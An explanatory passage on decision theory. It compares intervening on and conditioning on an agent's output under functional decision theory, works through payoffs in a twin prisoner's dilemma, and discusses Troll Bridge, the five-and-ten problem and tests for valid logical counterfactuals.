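FDT is usually defined by intervening on the output of the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential alternative, in which the agent conditions on that output, and say that nobody has defined the probabilities this would need. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues informally that conditioning is better because it lets agents cooperate when they are similar but not identical.

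Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably do so in different ways. Each approximation depends on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other. An agent that intervenes on the output of its own approximation therefore changes nothing about the other agent.

Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows what follows. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. For an agent that intervenes, the other cooperates with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. It defects. An agent that conditions treats its own act as evidence about the other's. If the two acts match with probability m, it gets:

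Cooperating: 2m

Defecting: m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m

Each agent cooperates if m is above 75%. Suppose each does what the ideal theory recommends with probability r, their errors are independent, and the two recommendations seem equally likely at the start. Then m is r² + (1 − r)². At r = 0.9, m is 82%, so both agents cooperate, but at r = 0.8, m is 68%, so both defect.

This cooperation can also break down once an agent has worked out what the ideal theory recommends, because its own act then provides no further evidence about the other agent, and defecting looks better again. The post allows for this by assuming that nothing "screens off" one act from the other. That assumption is more plausible for agents that find the ideal theory hard to work out than for agents facing a textbook problem.

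The post describes several ways agents that intervene could cooperate. They might use the same approximation, but the post calls this very unlikely. They might also treat the ideal theory's recommendation as the thing they are choosing, since both approximations depend on it. The post expresses doubt that this is legitimate, because an agent's choice may not affect the recommendation. As in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on which variable the agent sets.

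Conditioning does worse in other cases. The post acknowledges a problem called Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking case, in which people usually take the answer from intervention to be correct. The counterexample about proof length shows how this can happen. PA proves that option 1 would pay 0, so an agent whose probabilities respect PA must expect 0 conditional on taking option 1, unless it assigns taking that option probability zero. The agent therefore takes option 2, even if it is almost certain that PA is consistent. An agent that intervened on its output and held arithmetic fixed would expect 10 from option 1.

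### Which suppositions are valid

The theorems in this area establish what PA can prove about particular programs. Leong's forgetting, Schwarz's alternative and the case for logical conditioning are informal proposals, as are the attempts at a general test for valid logical counterfactuals.

A simple test would let an agent suppose anything it doesn't yet know to be false. Someone who hasn't checked whether 2,021 is prime can suppose that it is, and conclude that 4,042 has exactly two prime factors. Once she finds that 2,021 is 43 × 47, she drops the supposition. Similarly, an agent could suppose each possible output of its procedure until it knew which one the procedure returned. The test matches how people deliberate, and it prevents an agent from drawing absurd conclusions from something it has already refuted.

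However, the five-and-ten agent passes this test and still takes the $5. Before it chooses, it finds the spurious proof, combines that proof with the universe's code and learns that it won't take the $10. Under the test, it can then no longer suppose that it takes the $10. The agent would need some other rule, such as playing chicken, to keep both options open. The test also can't explain what we mean when we say, after the program has taken the $5, that it would have been better off with the $10.

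Even when a supposition is allowed, the agent has to know which other facts to hold fixed. Suppose someone guesses that a hidden coin shows heads, and it shows tails. If we hold the coin fixed, she would have been right if she had guessed tails. But if we hold fixed the fact that she guessed wrong, the coin would have shown heads. The probabilities of the guess and the coin don't favour either answer. We prefer the first because we know that her guess doesn't affect the coin. We would be just as confident that guessing whether a distant digit of pi is odd doesn't affect the digit, but we couldn't get this from a causal graph, because the digit has no causes.
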